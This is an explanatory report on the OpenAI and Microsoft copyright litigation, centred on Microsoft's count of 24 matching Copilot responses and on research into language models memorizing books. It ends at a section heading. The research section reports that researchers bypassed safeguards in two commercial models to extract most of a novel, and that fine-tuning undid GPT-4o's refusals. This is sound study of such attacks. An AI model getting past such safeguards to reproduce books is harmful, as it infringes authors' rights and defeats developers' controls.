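# Microsoft's claim that Copilot rarely copies books, made as it sells OpenAI's most capable model

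## The lawsuit, the products and the law of fair use

*In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* is a group of lawsuits before a federal court in Manhattan. Book authors and news publishers accuse OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and Microsoft, its partner and investor, of using their writing without permission to build AI systems. On 4 September 2026, Microsoft asked the court to rule, without a trial, that training such systems on books is lawful. Microsoft's *Memorandum of Law In Support Of Motion For Summary Judgment* (2026) relies partly on a count by the authors' own expert, who found only 24 responses with matching text in 8.2 million conversations with Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. The day before the filing, Microsoft had begun selling businesses access to GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's most capable model, according to *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a post on Microsoft's cloud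 blog. The Next Web's *Microsoft tells court Copilot rarely copies books* set Microsoft's claim that the model retains very little beside its sales pitch for how much the model can do.

### The authors, the publishers and the joined cases

The Authors Guild, a professional organization for published writers, sued OpenAI on 19 September 2023 with more than a dozen authors. The Authors Guild (2026) names John Grisham, George R.R. Martin, Jodi Picoult, Jonathan Franzen and Stacy Schiff among its co-plaintiffs. The plaintiffs want to represent a class of authors whose books OpenAI or Microsoft downloaded or otherwise reproduced. Microsoft became a defendant after the first complaint.

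The New York Times sued Microsoft and OpenAI in December 2023, and other news organizations filed their own suits. PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* (2026) lists these other plaintiffs as the publishers of the New York Daily News and seven other newspapers, the Center for Investigative Reporting, The Intercept, and Ziff Davis, which owns CNET and PCMag.

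By early 2025 there were twelve suits, eight in New York and four in Northern California, where the plaintiffs included the novelist Michael Chabon and the comedian Sarah Silverman. OpenAI wanted all of them heard in California. Microsoft would accept either place, and nearly all the plaintiffs who responded opposed combining the suits at all. On 3 April 2025 the Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation, a panel of federal judges that can send related suits to one court, chose New York. Its *Transfer Order* (2025) explains that every suit would need much the same evidence about how the companies trained their models, and that a single judge could avoid duplicate work and contradictory rulings. Judge Sidney Stein already had six of the eight New York suits.

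The plaintiffs who resisted combining the suits had a fair point that their cases differed. The authors objected mainly to the companies' use of their books as input, while the publishers also objected to output that repeats or closely summarizes their articles. The panel thought separate tracks could handle these differences, and the parties now file separate briefs in the "Books cases" and the "News cases". In *Case Management Order No. 1*, Judge Stein (2025) took over the twelve suits for pretrial proceedings, so they share a judge and a body of evidence, but each remains its own lawsuit. A suit by the journalist John Carreyrou joined them in May 2026, according to *John Carreyrou’s copyright suit v. OpenAI now officially joined with MDL cases* (2026), a post on Chat GPT Is Eating the World, a blog that follows AI copyright litigation.

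The authors' claims against Microsoft are fairly narrow. They allege that the company itself reproduced books to build training datasets, and that it shares liability for OpenAI's training. The only models in their complaint are OpenAI's, and Microsoft points out that the complaint contains no allegation about the output of any Microsoft product. So although Copilot conversations are evidence in the Books cases, the authors did not sue Microsoft over them.

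### What training does to a book

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. The network is a very long calculation whose results depend on adjustable numbers called parameters. Training repeatedly adjusts these numbers using a body of text. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, has about 1.76 trillion parameters, according to the Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation, which took the figure from the parties.

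A book goes into this process as a text file. Software splits the words into tokens, which are short words or parts of longer ones, and gives each distinct token its own number. It then cuts the sequence into excerpts. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) illustrates one training step with the excerpt "drink red wine with". The model uses its current parameters to assign a probability to each possible next word, say 35% to "chicken" and 20% to "beef". The training code compares these probabilities with the actual next word and computes the error, or loss.

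The loss for one prediction is usually −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token. If the text continues with "beef", the loss is −ln 0.20, or about 1.61. If the model had given "beef" a probability of 90%, the loss would have been about 0.11. The code then shifts the parameters slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats the process millions of times with other excerpts. To write, the finished model repeatedly predicts the next token, picks one and adds it to the text.

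Any one book is a tiny part of a leading model's training data. Microsoft says the disclosed training sets of leading models grew from 2 trillion tokens in 2023 to roughly 18 trillion by late 2024. A novel of 100,000 words has perhaps 130,000 tokens, less than a hundred-millionth of the larger figure. A popular book, however, may appear in the data many times, in full copies and in quotations.

The two sides describe this procedure differently. The Authors Guild's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026) calls it "guess-and-check" and stresses that each adjustment makes the model better at reproducing the "correct" answer, which is the author's own next word. OpenAI stresses the loss on text the model has never seen, which it treats as the main test of whether training has worked. Both accounts fit the arithmetic, because the loss falls whether a model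 gets better at English in general or at one particular passage. OpenAI concedes that nothing in this stage of training lets a model distinguish the common patterns of the language from patterns that are common only because a certain copyrighted work is popular.

After training, the model consists of numbers called parameters and contains no text files. The parties dispute whether those numbers can still amount to a copy of a book. Researchers call it memorization when a model retains training text in a form that lets it reproduce the text, and regurgitation when its output repeats that text word for word or nearly so. OpenAI follows the main training run with post-training, which teaches the model to hold a conversation and to refuse certain requests, including requests to recite copyrighted text.

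### The model and the products around it

An LLM by itself is of little use to most people. Microsoft compares it to an engine without the rest of the car. Copilot, which Microsoft first offered as Bing Chat, combines OpenAI models such as GPT-4 with web search, filters and other software. This software can give the model a web page to use in its answer, and it can block an answer before it reaches the user. OpenAI describes a similar filter in its own products. The company ran tests to find passages that its models were prone to repeat, and the filter checks new output against an index of those passages because checking against the entire training set would be infeasible.

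Microsoft Foundry, part of the Azure cloud service, sells businesses access to models that they can build applications around. Microsoft's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists a basic price of $10 per million tokens sent to the model and $50 per million tokens it returns. Foundry also offers content filters, access controls and monitoring, but Microsoft leaves each customer to choose and configure the controls that suit its use.

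A count of copied text in Copilot conversations depends on the model, its post-training, the filters, the text supplied by the search function, and the questions people asked. Another product using the same model could have a higher or lower count. A low count also does not establish how much text the model has memorized, because the model may be able to produce passages that no user requested or that a filter would have blocked.

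### Fair use, and who decides it

Copying a protected book without permission normally infringes the author's copyright. US law makes an exception for fair use, and section 107 of the copyright statute, the U.S. Code's *Limitations on exclusive rights*, gives criticism, news reporting, teaching and research as examples of purposes that may qualify. The statute then lists four factors for a court to consider:

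1. Purpose and character of the use: did the copier use the work for something new, or for the same thing as the original, and was the use commercial?
2. Nature of the copyrighted work: is it a creative work such as a novel, which copyright protects more strongly, or mostly a record of facts?
3. Amount used: how much of the work did the copier take, and was that much reasonable for the purpose?
4. Effect on the market: does the use damage the actual or potential market for the work, or its value?

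Lawyers call a use transformative if it has a further purpose or a different character, and much of the argument under the first factor is about whether a use qualifies. The judge weighs the factors together, with no fixed formula, and may consider other circumstances. The Authors Guild quotes the Second Circuit, the appeals court whose rulings bind Judge Stein, to argue that market effect is the most important factor. Microsoft argues that the first and fourth factors matter most when a use is transformative, which would give little weight to the facts that novels are highly creative and that training copies them in full.

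Because fair use is a defence, OpenAI and Microsoft have the burden of proving it. But OpenAI cites a 2024 Second Circuit ruling that the copyright owner must at least identify a market that the law recognizes and that the copying has harmed.

In *Google v. Oracle* (2021), the Supreme Court treated fair use as a mixed question of fact and law. A jury may have to settle disagreements about what happened, but the court decides the legal question of whether the use was fair. Summary judgment lets a court skip the trial when a jury has nothing left to decide. The party that asks for it must show that no "material" fact is in "genuine" dispute. A fact is material if it could change the outcome, and a dispute is genuine if a reasonable jury could find for the party opposing the request.

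If nobody disputes the expert's count of matches in the Copilot conversations, the judge can decide what it means in law without a jury. A disagreement over whether AI-written books reduce human authors' sales is harder to resolve without a trial. It could send the case to trial if the judge thinks such losses count under the fourth fair use factor and there is real evidence on both sides, but it isn't material if the judge thinks they don't count. Much of each side's brief is therefore about which facts matter.

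The authors filed their own motion on 4 September, asking the judge to reject the fair use defence. Judge Stein can grant one of the opposing motions, deny both, or decide some issues and leave the rest for a jury. Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* reported that a ruling was expected within months on whether the Times' News suit, or key parts of it, should go to trial.

### Acquiring books, training on them, repeating them

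Three acts run through the dispute, and a court could judge each of them differently.

OpenAI acknowledges that it trained GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on book collections from Library Genesis, or LibGen, a shadow library (a website that hosts unauthorized copies). The Authors Guild argues that these downloads were infringement on their own, whatever OpenAI did with the files later, because a court must examine each use separately. Microsoft replies that the downloads were a step in training and share its purpose. A California case against the AI company Anthropic shows why the disagreement matters. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup held that training on books was fair use but let the authors' claim over pirated copies go forward toward trial, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Right to Use Copyrighted Books to Train AI Models* (2025).

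Microsoft wants the court to declare training lawful. Training involves copying regardless of what the model later writes, because engineers copy the texts when they assemble a dataset and again when they run the training. Even if a model never repeated a sentence of Grisham's, engineers would still have copied his novels to train it, so the defence has to justify that copying by its purpose and its effect on the market.

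The authors also claim that ChatGPT's output infringes their copyrights, even when it doesn't repeat their books word for word. They object to its accurate summaries of their books and its outlines for possible sequels, according to a law firm's summary, Loeb & Loeb's *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025). The US government, which filed a brief supporting OpenAI, wants courts to consider such questions separately from training, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *US Government Backs Fair Use for AI Training in OpenAI Copyright Litigation*.

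The parties divide the conduct at issue differently. In their September motion the authors also count three acts, but their third is the alleged distribution of books between OpenAI and Microsoft, most details of which are blacked out in the public version. The news publishers count five stages, including "grounding", in which a product retrieves articles to help a model answer a question. Microsoft uses the Copilot count, which measures output, in its argument about training. It reasons that if repetition is this rare in ordinary use, it is neither the purpose nor the effect of training.

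## 2023 to early 2026: the authors' claims, the models in the case and the Copilot logs

Alter, Bird, Branch and colleagues (2023) sued Microsoft largely because, they alleged, it built and ran the computers on which OpenAI copied their books. The twelve nonfiction writers, who also included Stacy Schiff and Simon Winchester, filed their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* on 19 December 2023. They cited a 2020 press release in which Microsoft described a system with more than 285,000 processor cores and 10,000 graphics chips, built "in collaboration and exclusively for OpenAI". They alleged that OpenAI could not have trained GPT-3, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 without this system.

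The writers argued that Microsoft had made unlicensed copies itself, by creating and maintaining the system, and had also helped OpenAI make them. They alleged that Microsoft knew about the copying, because its engineers had worked closely with OpenAI's and would have seen that the training data included pirated books. They also argued that a company about to invest $13 billion would have found out when it examined the business. Much of this was inference, as is normal before plaintiffs have seen the other side's documents. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had made the inference easier a month earlier when he said of OpenAI in an interview, "We are below them, above them, around them."

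### Three claims against Microsoft

In June 2025 the authors combined their class actions into one complaint, with three claims against both companies. The first is direct infringement, and in Microsoft's case the authors allege that the company itself reproduced books to build training datasets. The second is vicarious liability, which makes a company liable for someone else's infringement if the company could have controlled it and profited directly from it. The third is contributory liability, for helping another party infringe.

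The direct infringement claim requires that Microsoft did some of the copying itself. Under a Second Circuit rule that Microsoft cites to deny responsibility for OpenAI's LibGen downloads, the direct infringer is the party whose deliberate act makes the copy. The 2023 complaint doesn't fit this rule very well, because it alleges that OpenAI designed the training while Microsoft built and operated the computer, which sounds more like helping than copying. The authors have still kept the claim. In its September brief, the Authors Guild (2026) argues that both companies copied the books, first when downloading them and again during training.

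The Supreme Court's 2026 decision in *Cox v. Sony* made the contributory claim harder to prove. Lower courts had allowed such claims against anyone who knew of an infringement and materially contributed to it. After *Cox*, the provider of a service is liable only if it intended the service to be used for infringement, which a plaintiff can show by proving that the provider actively encouraged infringement or tailored the service to it. On 6 August 2026, Judge Stein applied *Cox* and dismissed claims by the New York Times and the Daily News publishers that Microsoft had materially contributed to infringement by users. He also refused to let them switch to a new theory so late in the case. Both then dropped their contributory claims against Microsoft, but the authors declined to drop theirs, according to Microsoft (2026) in a separate motion to have the authors' claim thrown out.

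The authors answer that they had alleged tailoring all along, because they call the supercomputer "bespoke", "specialized" and "tailored" in their complaint. Microsoft replies that it tailored the machine to training, not to infringement. It also cites the authors' own argument that OpenAI could have trained on books in the public domain or paid for licences, either of which it could have done on the same computer. Microsoft's argument seems stronger, because a machine that can train on public-domain books as easily as on copyrighted ones has obvious lawful uses. If the authors lose this claim, they will still have the other two.

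### Why the authors did not sue over Copilot's answers

None of these claims depends on anything Copilot wrote. In 2023, the nonfiction authors named Bing Chat and Microsoft Copilot as products that earned money from the training. They cited a projection that OpenAI's technology could bring Microsoft more than $10 billion a year by 2026. As Microsoft stresses, the consolidated complaint doesn't challenge how the company's products work or how people use them.

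The authors are not seeking damages from Microsoft for the 24 matching responses. Their claims over training would survive even if the expert had found none, and finding 24,000 would not give them an additional claim against Microsoft under the present complaint. But a count that high would make it much harder for the company to argue that training has little to do with repetition.

The news publishers did attack Copilot's answers. MLex's *News outlets' examples of alleged infringement sustain copyright claims, US judge finds* (2025) reports that their examples of ChatGPT and Copilot allegedly repeating articles, including more than 100 pages of examples from the Times, helped their contributory infringement claims survive an early challenge. In June 2026, newspaper publishers were still alleging, in a marked-up *Third Amended Complaint* (2026), that the companies had known of many examples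 of infringement after the release of ChatGPT, Browse with Bing and Copilot. The publishers' interest in these products shaped the collection of Copilot conversations that Microsoft now relies on against the authors.

### The ruling on ChatGPT's summaries

The authors have a claim over output, but it concerns OpenAI's ChatGPT. On 27 October 2025, Judge Stein refused to dismiss it. OpenAI had argued that the complaint included no examples of the allegedly infringing answers, so the judge had nothing to compare with the books. It also argued that ChatGPT's book summaries resembled the summaries of news articles that he had already found too different from the originals to infringe.

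Judge Stein looked at examples that the authors had filed in response to OpenAI's motion. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Can’t Nix Claims ChatGPT Outputs Infringe Copyrights* (2025) reported that he relied on two about George R.R. Martin's books, a detailed summary of *A Game of Thrones* and an outline for an alternative sequel. He applied the "more discerning observer" test, which sets aside the parts of a work that copyright does not protect and asks whether the rest is substantially similar. Loeb & Loeb explain that he thought a reader could easily find the summary similar enough, because it conveyed the feel of the novel by repeating its plot, characters and themes. The outline also used protected elements of Martin's setting, plot and characters. The news summaries, by contrast, had only restated unprotected material in a different style and at a different length.

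The judge was ruling only on whether the claim could go ahead, which dep ​ends on whether a reasonable jury could side with the plaintiff. He expressly took no view on whether fair use would protect the answers. But the ruling shows a limit of the Copilot count. The authors' expert searched for responses with 30 matching words, so the search could miss a three-page retelling of a novel in fresh wording, even though a jury might find that the retelling infringed.

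### Seven models, none newer than GPT-4o mini

On the same date, Stein (2025), in *Opinion & Order*, decided which of OpenAI's models the authors could sue over. This appears to be docket entry 707, the order that Microsoft cites on the "models at issue". At a hearing on 22 May 2025, he had told the authors to include in their merged complaint only the products and claims already in their earlier complaints. They still added GPT-4V, GPT-4.5, the then unreleased GPT-5, and all "derivatives" and "successors" of the models they named. He struck these out, which left seven models: the original GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 along with the Turbo version of each, GPT-4o, and the smaller GPT-4o mini.

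OpenAI had named most of the models on the list in a written answer to the Authors Guild's questions. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who handles disputes over evidence in the litigation, used that answer to decide which models OpenAI had to provide information about, and Judge Stein adopted her list. GPT-3 was missing from OpenAI's answer, but everyone agreed that it belonged in the case. The nonfiction authors had mentioned GPT-5 in passing in 2023, as a forthcoming model for which the companies were allegedly making more unlicensed copies, but the list did not include it.

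Microsoft tried to keep GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini out of the claims against it, arguing that OpenAI had conceded their inclusion and that another company's concession should not bind it. Judge Stein rejected this argument, saying that Microsoft "slices the baloney too thin". He also refused to exclude Microsoft products that use the two models, such as the Office suite and Copilot. Microsoft did get the authors to agree that the case covers only models that OpenAI trained, not Microsoft's own, and only books, not magazines, films or songs.

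GPT-6 Astra is therefore outside the authors' case. Judge Stein struck the newer models because the authors had gone beyond what he allowed them to add, and he said nothing about whether training those models was lawful. If Microsoft wins the broad ruling it wants, litigants would surely cite the reasoning in lawsuits over later models. But the authors' claims concern models that were already old when Microsoft began selling Astra, and evidence about those models doesn't show how much text Astra can repeat.

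### The fight over the redesigned Copilot

Microsoft has used the name "Copilot" for different products. In October 2024 it released a rebuilt consumer version, developed by a new division under Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind. This version was separate from Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant for businesses. The news publishers sought internal documents about the consumer version through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over relevant evidence. Bishop described the resulting dispute in August 2025 in *Microsoft tries to keep its consumer Copilot out of New York Times*.

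Microsoft argued that the new Copilot did not exist when the publishers sued. It said an entirely new team had written the code on a different platform, so lawyers might have to collect material from hundreds of additional people. The publishers responded that the new Copilot did the same job as the old one and caused the same harm. Microsoft had confirmed that the new Copilot ran on GPT-4o, a model already in the litigation, and the publishers said they needed evidence about it to answer the fair use defence.

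The software around a model affects how often a product repeats text, so the old Copilot is not a reliable guide to the new one. This supports Microsoft's claim that the products differ, but it is also a good reason to let the publishers examine the new Copilot, particularly if Microsoft wants to make general statements about what "Copilot" does.

In an October order in the authors' case, Judge Stein rejected Microsoft's attempt to exclude all Copilot products with GPT-4o from the litigation. But he added that any request for evidence about them must be proportionate, meaning that its likely value has to justify the cost and trouble. Microsoft could therefore still object that a particular request was too burdensome. The order did not itself require Suleyman's team to hand over anything.

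### Twenty million ChatGPT conversations

The plaintiffs also wanted to see what people had typed into the chatbots and what came back. According to OpenAI (2025), the ChatGPT side of this dispute began in May 2024, when the news publishers asked for conversations related to their content. The authors asked for output related to their works a month later. OpenAI said it could not simply look these up, because it compresses old conversations before storing them. It said that to find every chat that mentions the New York Times, it would have to decompress and process billions of conversations.

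Meanwhile, some of the evidence was being lost as OpenAI deleted ChatGPT output. The publishers raised the deletion in January 2025, and Wang (2025) recalled in *Order* that she had at first refused their request to preserve all the output. A later order required OpenAI to keep output it would otherwise have deleted. In October 2025, the parties agreed to end that continuing duty, in the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025).

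In May 2025 the publishers proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion conversations. OpenAI offered up to 20 million. The publishers then asked the court for 120 million but eventually settled for 20 million. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025), OpenAI described these as a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024. The demand did not affect customers of ChatGPT's business and education versions, or developers who use OpenAI's models in their own software.

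OpenAI and the publishers had not agreed on how much of the sample the publishers would get. OpenAI expected to search it for the plaintiffs' works and hand over only the relevant conversations, while the publishers wanted all of it. The publishers estimated that relevant conversations made up 0.001% to 0.006% of ChatGPT conversations, or roughly 200 to 1,200 out of 20 million.

OpenAI objected that the other conversations belonged to people with no part in the lawsuit, who had confided in ChatGPT about their finances, immigration status and relationships. It was removing names and contact details, but a chat can still contain private information after those are removed. OpenAI also complained of a double standard, because Judge Wang had refused to make the Times hand over its own chat logs.

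In November 2025, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. She refused to reconsider on 3 December, and the next day told OpenAI to give the authors the same material. She found, in reasoning that also matters for the Copilot logs, that conversations reproducing an article are relevant to the publishers' claims, and that the rest are relevant to OpenAI's defence because they show what else people do with ChatGPT. Judge Stein upheld the orders on 5 January 2026. According to the National Law Review, he agreed that even a conversation containing none of the plaintiffs' work might help OpenAI argue fair use.

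An expert can also use the whole sample to calculate how common copying is. Suspicious chats alone can show that copying happens, but the expert needs the uneventful chats too to calculate a rate.

In March 2026, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported that the logs dated from before OpenAI introduced a filter against repeating protected books and articles. They could help show how much effect the filter had, although OpenAI may also have updated the models in the meantime.

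### Which Copilot conversations the expert received

In January 2026, the publishers were also pressing the court to make Microsoft provide Copilot conversations in a searchable format, with 9 January as a proposed deadline, according to Hoodline's *Chicago Tribune Joins Big City Brawl Over OpenAI's Missing ChatGPT Logs* (2026). By the time Microsoft filed its motions in September, it had given the plaintiffs' side 8.2 million conversations.

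Microsoft chose these conversations because they "hit on keywords implicating use of News Plaintiffs' websites", according to its explanation in The Verge's *Microsoft says virtually nobody was grabbing NYT articles through its chatbot*. They are not a random sample, and Microsoft considers them the most likely to contain the publishers' work. The Verge says the conversations went to the news publishers' expert, whereas Microsoft's brief against the authors calls Shawn Shan, who counted the 24 responses, the authors' expert. Both accounts give the same total, so they almost certainly concern the same set of conversations.

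This selection makes a low count more persuasive in the news publishers' case. If Copilot rarely repeats the Times even in conversations that involve the paper's website, it presumably does so less often in other conversations. The same reasoning doesn't work for novels, because a filter built around newspaper websites isn't especially likely to catch requests for a chapter of *The Street Lawyer* and may well leave most of them out.

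If one Copilot conversation in 1,000 asked about the text of a book, but only one in 10,000 did among conversations that match the newspaper keywords, the 8.2 million logs would include about 820 such requests, compared with 8,200 in a random sample of the same size. These shares are invented, and the real difference could be much smaller. The logs could even contain more book text than a random sample, since newspapers publish book reviews and extracts, which Copilot's search function might retrieve and quote. Either way, the share of these logs that match a book isn't an estimate of how often Copilot repeats books in general.

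In the passage of its brief that reports the count, Microsoft also doesn't give the keywords or the dates of the conversations, and refers only to its "LLM-based Copilot product". That description could fit the original Bing Chat, the redesigned consumer version or the assistant for businesses. It also doesn't identify the OpenAI model that wrote the answers or show whether Microsoft changed its filters during the period. The ChatGPT sample at least has a known time span and selection method.

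## What research has found about language models repeating books

Researchers outside the lawsuit have measured how much of a book an LLM can reproduce. They mostly use extraction tests, in which they try to make a model output text from its training data. None of these experiments used Copilot, but some used OpenAI's models, including GPT-4o, one of the seven models in the authors' case. The results help explain how a model can store much of a novel and still almost never repeat it to an ordinary user.

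### How a model memorizes a passage

A sentence that appears once among trillions of training tokens usually has little effect on a language model, because one training step changes the parameters only slightly and they must also fit all the other text. If the sentence appears hundreds of times, the small changes add up, and the model may give its exact wording a very high probability. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, compare this to a weighted die that lands on three 95% of the time. Most sentences could continue in many ways, but after the first few words of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B assigns by far the highest probability to each successive token of the novel.

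Language models are especially likely to repeat famous text because people copy it all over the internet. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested Phi 4, a Microsoft model whose developers did not train it on whole copyrighted books. They could extract text from only four small areas of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. These contained widely copied quotations, including lines from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama.

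Larger models also tend to memorize more. The version of Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters memorized most of Coates's book, while the version with 8 billion memorized far less. Developers can reduce memorization somewhat by removing duplicates from the training data, but researchers still don't fully understand why a model memorizes one passage and not another.

### The probability of an exact continuation

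To measure memorization, Cooper and colleagues take 100 tokens from a book, give the model the first 50, and calculate the probability that it continues with exactly the next 50. If *z* is the passage and *z*ₜ is its token number *t*, this probability is:

*p* = Pr(*z*₅₁ | *z*₁…*z*₅₀) × Pr(*z*₅₂ | *z*₁…*z*₅₁) × … × Pr(*z*₁₀₀ | *z*₁…*z*₉₉)

Each term is the probability of one correct token, given all the text before it. If a continuation had three tokens, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, *p* would be 0.36, so the model would produce the exact text in about 36 of 100 attempts.

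Small differences in the probability of each token have a large effect over 50 tokens. If each correct token has a probability of 90%, *p* is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, which is roughly one exact copy in 194 attempts. At 99% per token, *p* is about 61%, and two attempts will usually be enough. At 50%, an exact copy would take more than a quadrillion attempts on average. The team counted a passage as extracted if *p* was at least 0.1%, which requires an average of about 87% per token.

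A model can match a short phrase without having memorized it, so studies count only passages above a minimum length. The usual minimum is 50 tokens, or about 37 words, according to Cooper (2026) in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*. The Copilot count used a slightly lower minimum of 30 words.

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, measured how misleading short matches can be as evidence of memorization. They tested OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public, on Wikipedia entries from before and after its training. The model correctly completed 7.54% of the 10-token passages it had seen and 1.84% of comparable passages it had not. About 24% of the apparent memorization was therefore predictable wording.

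The same kind of comparison on books found that, for Llama 3.1 70B, the lowest probability that still counted as evidence of memorization was between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹, depending on the book, because comparable unseen text scored so low. Even at 10⁻²¹, someone making a billion attempts a second would wait about 30,000 years for one exact copy. A model may therefore have memorized a lot of text that will never appear in any log of its answers. The team now wants to call text extractable only if the model has memorized it and will almost certainly produce it within a realistic number of attempts.

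### Most books hardly at all, a few almost entirely

In the largest of these book studies, Cooper and colleagues (2025) tested 14 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000. They picked half the books at random and chose the rest by hand, including popular novels and books by authors suing Meta. They calculated *p* for 100-token passages starting every ten characters in each book, then worked out how much of the book lay within at least one extractable continuation.

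For Llama 3.1 70B, most of the books had less than 2% coverage, but the model had memorized George Orwell's *1984* almost completely. At a threshold of a 1% chance of an exact continuation, 91% of the first Harry Potter novel was extractable, compared with 0.38% of *Sandman Slim* by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors suing Meta.

An average does not show this variation. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized only about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from Books3, but it could still have memorized all of *1984*. Memorization also differs between models of similar size. Llama had memorized about 49% of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist*, compared with 6% for a model from Alibaba and 4% for one from DeepSeek.

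A high score doesn't mean that anyone could recover the book from start to finish, because the test supplies the preceding 50 tokens each time. For Harry Potter, however, the team gave Llama only the first few words and had it continue from its own output. Llama produced a near-perfect copy of the 304-page book, scoring 0.992 on a similarity scale where 1 is identical. Most of the differences were in formatting and spelling.

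The researchers also ran the passage test on books published after Llama was trained, and could extract only copyright notices and popular quotations. This is good evidence that the test detects memorization and not just skilful guessing.

They argue that class actions are poorly suited to claims about memorization, since a model may have memorized one author's book and almost nothing of another's. This could be a problem for the proposed class action against OpenAI and Microsoft, though less so for its claims over training, which don't depend on memorization.

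### Commercial models and their safeguards

In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to extract 13 books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. They had to bypass safeguards in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, but not in Gemini 2.5 Pro or Grok 3. They counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words, to avoid including coincidental matches.

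| Model | Share of first Harry Potter novel recovered | Longest passage from it, in words | Longest passage from *A Game of Thrones*, in words | Cost of the main Harry Potter run |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | 1,091 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | 138 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | 836 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | 0 | $1.37 |

These results come from each model's best run, and the settings differed, so they don't rank the models fairly. Harry Potter was an extreme case, and most experiments recovered 10% of a book or less. All four models failed the first stage of the test on a novel published in July 2025, after their training.

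GPT-4.1's figure of 4% is low partly because the model refused to continue at the end of the first chapter, after producing about 3,200 words of Harry Potter. The researchers found that starting from other chapters could reveal different memorized text, so 4% is a minimum for what GPT-4.1 had memorized. Still, the low figure suggests that OpenAI's safeguards made extraction harder.

GPT-4.1 produced no passage long enough to count as extracted from *A Game of Thrones*, by George R.R. Martin, one of the plaintiffs. It did write its own version of the opening, with Martin's characters and much of his plot. Ahmed and colleagues treat such text as a failed extraction and don't draw strong conclusions from their few examples. But the text GPT-4.1 wrote resembles the ChatGPT answers about Martin's books cited in the claim that Judge Stein allowed to proceed.

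### What fine-tuning brings out

In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues tested GPT-4o on 81 copyrighted books. The unmodified model never produced a matching passage longer than 26 words, so a search for 30 matching words would have found nothing. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o and two other models, giving them additional training on a creative writing task. The fine-tuned models produced single matching passages of more than 460 words, even from books not in the additional training data.

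Fine-tuning on Haruki Murakami's novels led the models to reproduce text by more than 30 other authors. Fine-tuning on made-up stories had much less effect. Liu and colleagues conclude that the original training had put the books into the models and that the safeguards had only hidden them. They found a similar pattern in the largest Llama 3.1 model, which reproduced far more text before Meta trained it to behave as a chatbot.

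The best-known number from this work, that models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books, is much weaker evidence. Cooper, who co-wrote the studies of Llama and the commercial models, criticized it in September 2026 after current and prospective plaintiffs asked him about the paper it came from. The measure counts matches of only five words, pooled from 100 attempts at each part of a book. The prompts also contained details of the passages the models were supposed to reproduce, so a capable model could have reassembled some phrases from those details.

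A revised version of the paper breaks down the matches by length, and the results support much of his criticism. In the tests across different authors, matches covered about 49% of a book on average, but matches of five to nine words accounted for 77% of that coverage. Matches of 50 words or more covered less than 3% of an average book. Some books were far above that average. With the fine-tuned GPT-4o, long matches covered 69% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*.

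Cooper accepts that the long passages are real extraction. He doubts they could replace a purchased book, because the prompts required a copy of the book and the output was in scattered pieces. He estimates that the GPT-4o part of the experiment alone cost about $11,500.

### Copying in ordinary conversations

Most people do not run extraction tests. In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when users ask for a letter, a tutorial or a film review. They gave 3,696 ordinary requests to models including GPT-4o and searched 10 terabytes of web text for passages matching the answers. They also examined about 73,000 real conversations with older models.

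On average, 7% to 15% of a model's output consisted of exact matches of at least 50 characters, or roughly eight words. The rates were similar in the real conversations. Many of these matches were stock phrases that anyone might write. About 2.5% of the answers included a match of 100 characters, and only 0.01% included a match of 1,000 characters.

Chance can't explain all of this copying. The models' text overlapped with the web almost twice as much for news events from before the end of their training as for later events. People given the same tasks generally overlapped less, apart from some film reviewers who had plainly copied other reviews.

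The models' explanatory writing overlapped with existing text at least three times as much as their creative writing did. Six of the nine longest matches that the researchers examined contained computer code. Telling the models not to reproduce existing text reduced the average overlap, but occasional matches of 600 to 700 characters remained.

This was a study of web text, and a search for particular novels would probably find even less. It also used different measures from the extraction tests, so the rates can't be compared directly. Liu and colleagues' tests of GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning allow a closer comparison. They also suggest that a model that repeats almost nothing in normal use may still reproduce long passages for someone who makes a deliberate effort to get them.

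### Do the parameters contain the book?

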